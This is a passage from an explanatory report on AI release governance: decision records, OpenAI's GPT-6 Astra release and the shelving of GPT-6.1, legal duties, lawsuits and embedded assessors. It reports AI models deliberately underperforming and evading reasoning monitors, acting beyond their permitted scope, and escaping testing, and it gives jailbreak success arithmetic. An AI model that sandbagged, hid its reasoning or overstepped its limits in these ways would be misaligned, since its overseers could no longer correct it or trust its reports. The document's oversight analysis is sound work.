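A model that assembles a report also has to decide which records to open. Tafveez tested four models on a similar choice. In 900 scenarios about deploying a system in areas such as healthcare and cybersecurity, each model could either look at the safety evidence first or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and calling off the deployment scored zero. The scenarios varied in how likely a problem was, how serious it would be, the penalty for looking, and how the evidence was presented. Each model faced every scenario five times.

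The table shows how often the models looked. The first three columns of results come from scenarios that directly offered a named report. The last column comes from a separate set of 50 scenarios in which models had to look through background records.

| Model | Overall | As severity rose from negligible to high | As likelihood rose from 10% to 70% | As cost rose from 0 to 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
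| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% to nearly 100% | Stayed near 100% | 100% to 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% to 98% | 60% to 81% | 100% to 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% to nearly 100% | 60% to 74% | 100% to 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% to 89% | 40% to 53% | 100% to 18% |

The models paid surprisingly little attention to likelihood. Suppose that every problem would cause a failure, and that a model would always call off the deployment after finding one. Looking then saves 150 points whenever there is a problem, so its value is 150 times the probability:

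- 10% chance of a problem: 150 × 0.10 = 15 points
- 70% chance of a problem: 150 × 0.70 = 105 points

Looking deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points in most scenarios. A model that only maximized points would therefore look only when the deduction was at most 10 if the chance was 10%, but at any of these deductions if the chance was 70%. Its rate of looking would rise from 50% to 100%. Sonnet, GPT-5.5 and o3 increased their rates by only 13 to 21 percentage points.

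Once the models had seen a serious finding, they halted the deployment in 88% to 100% of the cases that called for it. The greater danger was that they never looked. Asking a model to explain its decision may not reveal the reason for it. In a follow-up with cases where the models had declined to look, Tafveez raised the likelihood of a problem to 70%. Sonnet mentioned the change in over 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

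The experiment was artificial because the models were told that evidence was available and what it would cost. In real work, a model might not notice that anything was missing, or it might look for evidence more readily because no cost was stated. The effect of severity is also hard to interpret, since the most serious problem involved discrimination and legal risk as well as greater harm. Even so, a company shouldn't leave an AI agent to choose which safety records to read for an evaluation report. It can give the agent a list of required records and check the logs to confirm that the agent opened them.

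### Fitting the checks into a release schedule

A launch team could reasonably object that it has no time for these checks. The DeepMind review took about four person-months. METR sent Anthropic its first list of disagreements after 19 days and its finished review after 52. The robot company exercise lasted 12 weeks and still left parts of the analysis undone. If a competitor is about to release a better model, the harm from a delay that long could outweigh the benefit of the checks.

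Much of the benefit comes early, though. The DeepMind reviewers noticed many of the main problems on their first reading, and say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. A reviewer inside the company has that contact, and can also begin before the final tests, because the decision question, the description of the system and the routes to harm don't depend on the scores. Even then, a full review may be too slow for a company that releases a model every few weeks. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues leave open whether a quicker cycle is possible.

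Testing the decider takes less time. In the sample tests, a decider explains the system and then answers questions for 15 minutes, or spends 90 minutes looking for flaws in the analysis. A company could fit both into a morning, with preparation beforehand. It could ask a few questions before a small pilot that it can end the same day, and the full set before publishing weights, which it cannot recall.

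If there is no time to check a claim before launch, the page should list it as unreviewed, just as STREAM asks developers to disclose how long they spent interpreting results. The decider can then postpone the launch or approve a narrower release that doesn't depend on that claim. For instance, if nobody has checked the coding assistant's emergency drills, the decider could let the first customers use it only while staff are on duty to stop it.

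## Making the decision, recording it and reopening it

After reading the coding assistant's report and answering questions about it, the decider still has to choose what happens to snapshot 14. The launch team has asked for 40 customers and 90 days. The decider can agree or refuse, but many of the best answers fall between the two. The decider has to write down such an answer precisely enough for other people to check that the company kept to it.

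### Options between approval and refusal

The decider can delay the release until named evidence arrives. If the evidence isn't named, nobody can tell when the delay should end, and commercial pressure will probably end it. In July 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed a model whose weights the company planned to publish. According to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*, he wanted more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and didn't know how long they would take. An open-ended delay is reasonable when testers can't predict what they will find, but the decider can still list the tests and set a date to review the results. An overseer may also be able to delay a release. OpenAI (2025) wrote in February that its board's Safety and Security Committee could do so until the company had resolved safety concerns.

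Restricted access limits the model to people the company has selected. It suits abilities that help defenders as much as attackers, such as finding flaws in software. The company has to check who the users are, and anyone who steals a user's password gets the same access.

In a staged release, the company widens access step by step and learns from each step. OpenAI did this internally with GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass new alignment evaluations and go through a period of restricted use before staff could use it widely as a coding agent. Stages help only if somebody looks at the results of one before starting the next. If the second stage begins on a fixed date three days later, the company has only briefly delayed a general release.

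The company can also withhold some of a model's abilities when releasing it. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). Withholding a tool is more secure than training the model to refuse, because a clever user may talk the coding assistant out of a refusal but can't talk it into using a web connection it doesn't have.

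Withdrawal means switching a model off or going back to an earlier version. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the old GPT-4o in April 2025. Before approving a release, the decider should ask whether the previous version is ready to run and how long the switch would take. Published weights can't be withdrawn, as Altman pointed out, and that is a good reason to be more willing to delay their release.

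### The fields of a decision record

A decision record can fit on two pages. It starts with the launch team's question and the decider's answer, so that readers can see what the decider changed. It then identifies the model snapshot with a label, such as "Snapshot 14". Because an engineer could attach the label to the wrong file by mistake, staff add a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. They also list the versions of the filter and the monitor.

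Under "evidence relied on", the decider lists the few results that the decision depends on. A company that later corrects a result needs to find every decision that relied on the old figure, and a reference to the whole evaluation report would be much less useful for that. OpenAI, for example, corrected some of Astra's health scores 19 days after release.

Each accepted gap needs a specific reason. For example, "No customer will have web access" explains why an untested cell on the coverage map doesn't matter for this release, while "The risk seems low" could apply to any gap.

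The decider describes the residual risk by writing who could be hurt and how, and then gives numbers. For example, the decider might cut the coding assistant's release to 10 customers for 30 days. The original 40 customers would have sent 500 requests involving malware a day, and the upper bound on the rate of harmful answers was 6.7%.

- Requests: 500 × 10/40 = 125 a day
- Harmful answers: 125 × 6.7% = up to about 8 a day, or 250 in 30 days

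Staff can read 125 exchanges a day, which they couldn't easily do with 500.

Every condition needs an owner, a check and a consequence. "Usage will be monitored" has none of these. Dissenters should write their own entries, with the decider's reply beneath, because a summary by the person they disagree with tends to understate their objections.

The approval ends on its expiry date even if nothing goes wrong, and reopening events end it early. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to record the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold, which is a useful template for defining these events. For models under the European Union's AI Act, if OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification, it completes a new risk assessment and updates its report as appropriate. It may also run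 lighter tests when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed.

This is a commitment to reassess the risk and revise a document. It doesn't specify whether customers can keep using the model in the meantime, so anyone who adopts a similar commitment should decide that in advance.

The last field is the name of the person who accepts the risk. If the chief executive has delegated the decision, the record should include the delegation. The signature should go under a sentence such as "I accept the residual risk described here", because signing under a word like "reviewed" or "noted" doesn't commit the signer to accepting the risk.

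A company's lawyers may dislike this record, because a signed list of known gaps could look bad in court. However, the coverage map already lists the gaps, and the record at least shows that somebody considered them and had reasons for the decision.

Here is a specimen for the coding assistant, with invented people and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | May programmers at 40 business customers use snapshot 14 for 90 days, with their code, a terminal and the web, behind our malware filter and with a monitor on every session? |
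| Decision | Restrict. Ten customers may use it for 30 days with their code and a terminal, while a user is present. No web access and no overnight work |
| Snapshot | Snapshot 14, fingerprint 7c1e-90ab; filter version 6; monitor version 3 |
| Evidence relied on | Harmful answers to malware requests: 0 in 300. Password leaks without web access: 0 in 500. Unauthorised actions without web access: 0 in 300 tasks. Emergency drills: 20 successes in 20. Security flaws: 14 in 200 programs |
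| Gaps accepted, and why | Novice study unfinished: staff will read every exchange about malware. One password leak on snapshot 12, cause unknown: it happened with web access, which this release lacks. Only ten tricks in the password tests: customers will keep live passwords out of the code they share |
| Residual risk | A customer's employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could obtain working malware: up to about 8 harmful answers a day, and more with a skilled attacker. Security flaws could expose the customers' own users: 4% to 11% of programs. Staff might fail to stop a serious failure within 10 minutes: up to 14% of cases |
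| Conditions | The support lead's team reads each malware exchange by 6 p.m. the next day. The security lead confirms every morning that web access is off. Account managers check weekly that customers review the code before using it and keep live passwords out of it. If anyone misses a check, access stops that evening |
| Dissent | Joan Pike, reviewer: "The novice study is due on 12 March. We should wait 11 days." Reply: "A bad result will reopen this decision, and we can end access within an hour." Three other reviewers would have allowed overnight work with the monitor on |
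| Expiry | 31 March 2027, 6 p.m. Access ends then unless the decider signs a new record |
| Events that reopen the decision | Three of the 20 novices produce working malware; any password leak; any harmful answer; any change to the model, filter or monitor. Access stops until the decider signs again |
| Risk accepted by | Ruth Haldane, chief executive, 1 March 2027 |

Pike may be right, since 11 days is a short wait. If the pilot goes badly before 12 March, Haldane will have to explain why she didn't take the advice.

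### GPT-6 Astra, from evidence to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra can be compared with this record. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber abilities. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Along with pauses and extra monitoring, it promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to an official quoted by Axios.

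OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to determine that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser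 and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

Although this evidence is strong, OpenAI still had to use judgement. One way to meet the threshold is to break into "many" hardened critical systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. The company chose the more cautious reading.

It also determined that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. On a set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with Sol's 59%. If an attacker could make 10 independent attempts at that rate, at least one would succeed 59% of the time:

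- 1 − 0.915^10 = 0.59

Real attempts aren't independent, and production filters would block some of them. But the calculation shows why OpenAI couldn't rely on refusals alone for a model this capable, and why it mattered who would get access.

The release on 3 September combined several of the options. Selected organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got the model first. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations.

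OpenAI planned to widen this access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" between helping defenders and preventing misuse. Nobody outside the company could check whether it had met that condition. Figures would have helped, such as the share of legitimate requests that Astra refused and the number of confirmed attacks.

OpenAI also released Astra with a known gap in one of its safeguards, a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed on launch day that this reasoning had become less revealing than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI went ahead because, it said, the problem had appeared largely when testers asked for it, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. A known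 gap and the reasons for accepting it belong in a decision record, though the second reason is weaker than it looks, because a model that was good at hiding misbehaviour would also do well in those tests.

### What should have reopened the Astra decision

In late September, results became public from pre-release tests of Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In simulated software projects, the model completed an unauthorised attack on the software's supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and did it anyway.

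This conflicts with OpenAI's finding that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both findings may be accurate, because the tests differed. AISI ran Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. But OpenAI had given better alignment as a reason for the release. If the decider had AISI's results on 3 September, the record should explain why the results didn't change the decision. If the results arrived later, the decider should have reopened the decision.

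A new use can also undermine an approval. On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. The appendix documented the change, but the rules for the coding assistant would have required a new signed decision for always-on use, as they do for overnight work.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after internal tests found more deception and unauthorised action than in its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, but an agent that keeps working past obstacles may also bypass restrictions.

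GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's highest level of dangerous cyber ability and went on sale. OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved, and according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the issue wasn't simply that the model was more powerful. Nobody could have predicted both outcomes from a capability rating. Mint also notes that a different model gained internet access on 20 September, so that incident wasn't direct evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra.

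The news broke the day before OpenAI's developer conference, when a company would usually rather announce a new model than cancel one. This suggests that whoever decided had real power to refuse a release.

It is less clear whether they refused the release or delayed it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model, perhaps for later versions of GPT-6. In November, OpenAI listed GPT-6.1 Astra among models it holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards, which sounds like a delay. If so, OpenAI should say which test results would end the delay. If they refused the release, an improved model should be submitted as a new snapshot and get a new decision.

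### Who decided

The public knows who was supposed to decide, because OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the final decision to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates. Altman is therefore answerable for it by default.

OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September use "we" throughout and don't identify who made the decisions. They also don't give the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, or mention whether anyone dissented or whether the board's committee considered a delay. Altman defended the August slowdown in public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and Jain explained the later cancellation, but either of them may have been speaking for someone else who made the decision.

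It is also hard to tell who was responsible for the evidence. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The company may have a full record that includes the approver's name. It has some reason to withhold the name, since a person who approved a dangerous model could receive threats. But it could publish the approver's role, the date and the number of dissenters without putting anyone at risk.

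### Rules that support the record

Recording release decisions protects nobody if a model can be released without a record, so silence must never count as approval. OpenAI set a similar default in August for its research systems. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so people who want to continue have to show that it is safe.

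That rule still depends on somebody acting. On 20 September a person began investigating within minutes of the alert, but the training run continued for more than two hours. If the rule covers that kind of alert, staff should have paused the run much sooner. A release gate can avoid this problem because the model stays where it is if nobody acts.

The software that controls releases should enforce the default. Before it makes a model available, it checks that:

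- the named decider, or the authorised stand-in, has signed the record
- the model's fingerprint matches the record
- the expiry date hasn't passed
- nobody with a veto has used it

The software should never unlock a release because of a test score, though a bad score can keep it locked. The technology for this is ordinary, and OpenAI already lists approval by several people among the controls that protect its unreleased weights. Stopping a model should be easier than releasing it, so any engineer on duty should be able to lock the system again without a signature.

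Engineers may worry that waiting for permission will delay urgent repairs. If attackers find a way round the malware filter on a Saturday, the engineer can lock the system at once, and the stand-in can sign a short record for the version with the improved filter. That record expires on Monday evening.

The remaining rule is that people who object to a decision can take their objection to someone above the decider without being punished for it. A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard this is to guarantee. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It said they had broken its policies on sensitive information and were not dismissed for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

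The researchers disagreed in an open letter, saying that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak", as reported in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. For months he had warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, a problem that OpenAI itself disclosed when it released Astra. He believes he lost his job because of these warnings. By his account in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but put nothing in writing.

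Outsiders can't tell who is right. Having raised concerns shouldn't protect staff from dismissal for leaking secrets, and OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, his former colleagues have no way of knowing what they may still say to an outside assessor. A company can reduce this problem by having a board member review the written reasons before it dismisses or demotes anyone who has recorded a dissent in the past year. The board member should be outside that person's chain of command, and the employee should receive a copy of the reasons. Some people will still be too frightened to sign a dissent, so they should be able to send one to the board's committee in confidence.

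### How decision records fail

The most common failure is probably setting a condition that nobody monitors. A decider may require the model to stay within its sandbox, for example, but assign nobody to check. According to Forlini, OpenAI did not learn of the July attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. In the coding assistant's record, the weak point is the daily reading. The support team will read carefully in the first week, but by the third, after 2,000 harmless exchanges, someone will start skimming. The security lead could test the readers each week with planted harmful answers, the same way one would test an AI grader.

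Expiry dates also pass unnoticed, or somebody renews the approval by changing only the date. The decider should refuse to renew without at least one new piece of evidence from the model's use. An exception based on a planned launch should end when the company cancels the launch. For example, OpenAI reviews its model reports every six months and considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. If a review of the current model had fallen due in mid-September 2026, the plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October could have excused OpenAI from updating the report, even though it dropped the plan two weeks later.

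A committee in which no one is answerable is the hardest failure to repair afterwards. Suppose the minutes on the coding assistant read, "The committee noted the results and was content to proceed." A month later a customer's passwords leak. The security expert says she assumed the product manager knew about the leak on snapshot 12, the product manager says he left security to her, and the chair says nobody objected. All of them may be telling the truth. With Haldane's name on the record, investigators would at least know whom to ask first, and they could see from the entry about snapshot 12 what she knew when she signed.

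## Outside assessors and legal duties

Ruth Haldane's signature on the coding assistant's record makes her answerable inside her company, but people outside may never see that record. None of the main rules in Europe or the United States requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. Outsiders therefore depend on what the law requires the company to disclose and on which assessors the company agrees to let in.

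### Rules that apply at the release gate

The European Union comes closest to requiring a decision record. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had safety duties since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Most large developers meet these duties by following the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document from July 2025. A company that hasn't signed the code, such as Meta, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

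A company that follows the Code decides in advance how much systemic risk (risk of large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons) it will accept. It goes ahead with a model only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. It then writes a model report that gives a detailed justification, lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and explains how the company reached its decision. The company sends the report to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for these models, and the public gets at most a summary.

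The company has to send the report by the time it releases the model, though in some cases it may send an interim version then and complete it up to 15 business days later. So the regulator may not read the reasons until the day customers get the model. The Commission can later order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but this is of little use once the weights are public.

The Code also requires the company to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring this work, and providing internal assurance. Committees can fill these roles, so a company could comply without making one person answerable for a release. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searched early and found no qualified evaluators.

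Companies also have to report serious incidents to the AI Office, with deadlines that depend on the harm, such as 10 days for a death. Models can misbehave badly without causing this kind of harm. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed an incident involving a German wiki. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that the Code's deadlines don't cover such events.

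California relies more on public disclosure. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of those assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It doesn't have to hire outside evaluators or name the person who approved the release. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

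Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind the law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting it into practice. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. One weakness is that each company writes the framework the state will hold it to, and a vague framework is easy to follow. California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be.

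New York and Illinois have followed California's example. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state then rewrote the Act to resemble California's disclosure law. The ban would have let a court examine the decision to release a model, whereas under a disclosure law a court mostly examines whether the company told the truth about that decision.

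Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits starting in 2028. If a company releases a model every few weeks, a yearly audit comes too late to check each release. But an auditor could still check from the past year's decision records whether anyone monitored the conditions in them, which is hard for a busy company to do itself.

President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force, and nobody can sue a company for ignoring it. The accord has still had some effect. OpenAI cited its commitments under it when announcing new outside assessments in November, ITPro reported.

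Government testing is voluntary too. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's arrangements with the American and British testing institutes as voluntary agreements, so the institutes can't insist on seeing a model before its release. They may also run out of time. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute couldn't verify the final version of the safeguards, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

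### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A government that can't stop a release can still sue afterwards. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face breach. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second is that the unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Both claims rest on general laws that the state could use against any business.

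According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs before the breach that its agents were escaping, while it assured the public that it conducted testing under strict controls and constant oversight. The complaint refers to more than 80 times that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. The company reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

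OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The claims in the lawsuit are still allegations.

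The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. Two defendants have names so far, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated each of the 80 occasions as one violation by both:

- 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

That sum would be very small for OpenAI. A court might reach a far larger one by counting violations differently, for example by the number of people a statement misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and these remedies could cost it more under either count.

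The lawsuit is about testing, but companies also make safety claims when they release models. If a public claim doesn't mention a gap that appears in the signed decision record, a state's lawyers could use the record to argue that the claim was misleading. A company worried about this would be safer making its public claims match the record than keeping no record, because the test results and emails would still exist.

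OpenAI also has duties that its competitors lack. When it restructured, state attorneys general got it to make commitments about safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes these decisions as the narrow area where the nonprofit foundation kept total control, and argues that the foundation must therefore answer for the Hugging Face incident. If so, the foundation shares responsibility with the chief executive for a bad release decision.

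### The embedded assessors

Outside testers usually get a model for a short time and see little of how the company trained or monitored it. An embedded assessor works inside the company and can see some of its internal records. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent embedded assessors the same access as employees. According to thezvi, Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

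Later that month OpenAI published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the principles give the company time to fix problems before the findings are published. Such a delay is normal for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit if they read about it before it was fixed. For a release decision, however, the delay means the public may learn of a problem only after the model is on sale.

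On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Time and access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, flagged behaviour and monitoring systems |
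| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's own tests missed | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

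The four arrangements differ in how independent they are. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks its arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Transluce, at the more independent end, takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and a place to work.

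Transluce has also published its terms in unusual detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests, any refusals and how those refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce controls the text of its report, though OpenAI may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

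Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This limit is awkward for anyone interested in release decisions, since every model is internal until the company decides to release it. But the board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, including those results.

Apollo's terms also distinguish its conclusions from the evidence it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain these limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

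### Whether this is employee-level access

Critics say OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the scopes are very narrow. She said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots.

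The rule may also discourage people from speaking, so soon after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues why those conversations were happening at all after Altman's public commitment.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but OpenAI's own announcement supports part of the criticism. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that METR's assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed, which was a broad survey of misalignment. METR had also written in October that outside researchers should ideally have access to code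 and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying similar questions would have.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and ask the company to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors would get some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

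The absence of standards explains why the terms vary, but the terms still don't match the promise. Even without an industry standard, it is clear that OpenAI's employees can read Slack. Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, so the critics are right on this narrow point.

How much the shortfall matters is less clear, because it depends on the claim under review. METR can look for misbehaviour in one training run's transcripts without reading staff messages. An assessor who wanted to know whether staff had objected to a release, and whether the decider had heard them, would need the messages and the freedom to talk to anyone. thezvi notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. No assessor in this phase will find out, for instance, what the Safety Advisory Group recommended before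 the release of Astra. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

The new arrangements are still a large improvement in the time they give assessors. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site, at most 18 working days between them. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Apollo's six people will have roughly 500 working days.

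### Whether the company can point to the assessor

An outside assessor can make the person who decides on a release more accountable by finding faults that the company's own staff let through, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey and outside reviewers did with Google DeepMind's safety case. A chief executive can fire or overrule an employee who raises a problem, but has less power over an organisation that can publish its objections. Transluce's full report will go to a committee that can delay a release, so an executive who ignored a serious finding would have to defend that choice to the committee.

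Outside review can also become an excuse. When OpenAI answered California's lawsuit, it cited, among other steps, the publication of independent reports on the breach. Publishing them is fair evidence that the company investigated, but it has no bearing on whether the original decisions were sound. An assessor's name can also make readers trust something the assessor never checked. A reader who learns that a government institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards will probably assume that it tested the ones customers got, whether or not it did.

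Responsibility can also be unclear during the tests. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had found incidents in which its models acted beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. Some of these evaluations use deliberately lowered safeguards. The partner could blame the model, while OpenAI could blame the partner's setup. But OpenAI chose to supply a dangerous model on those terms, and a company should treat that choice as a release decision, with a named decision-maker and written conditions.

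Assessors have some ways to avoid endorsing a release without good grounds. In February 2026 Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and it lists that refusal among the results on its *Scheming research* page. Anthropic released the model anyway, but it couldn't claim Apollo's support. Refusing is harder for an assessor that hopes to be invited back, and all four of OpenAI's assessors depend on the company's goodwill for the broader access they want. Much of that pressure would go away if assessors had a legal right of access, or if the company couldn't replace its auditor at will.

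Timing matters more than either. Apollo's pilot lasts four months, and Transluce's terms don't require OpenAI to hold back a model until the report is ready. An assessment that arrives after the release can't inform the decision to release, though it can embarrass whoever made that decision or improve the next one. A company that wants outside review to affect a release should give the assessor the release version early, and let whoever approves the release see the findings, with any complaints about access, before deciding.

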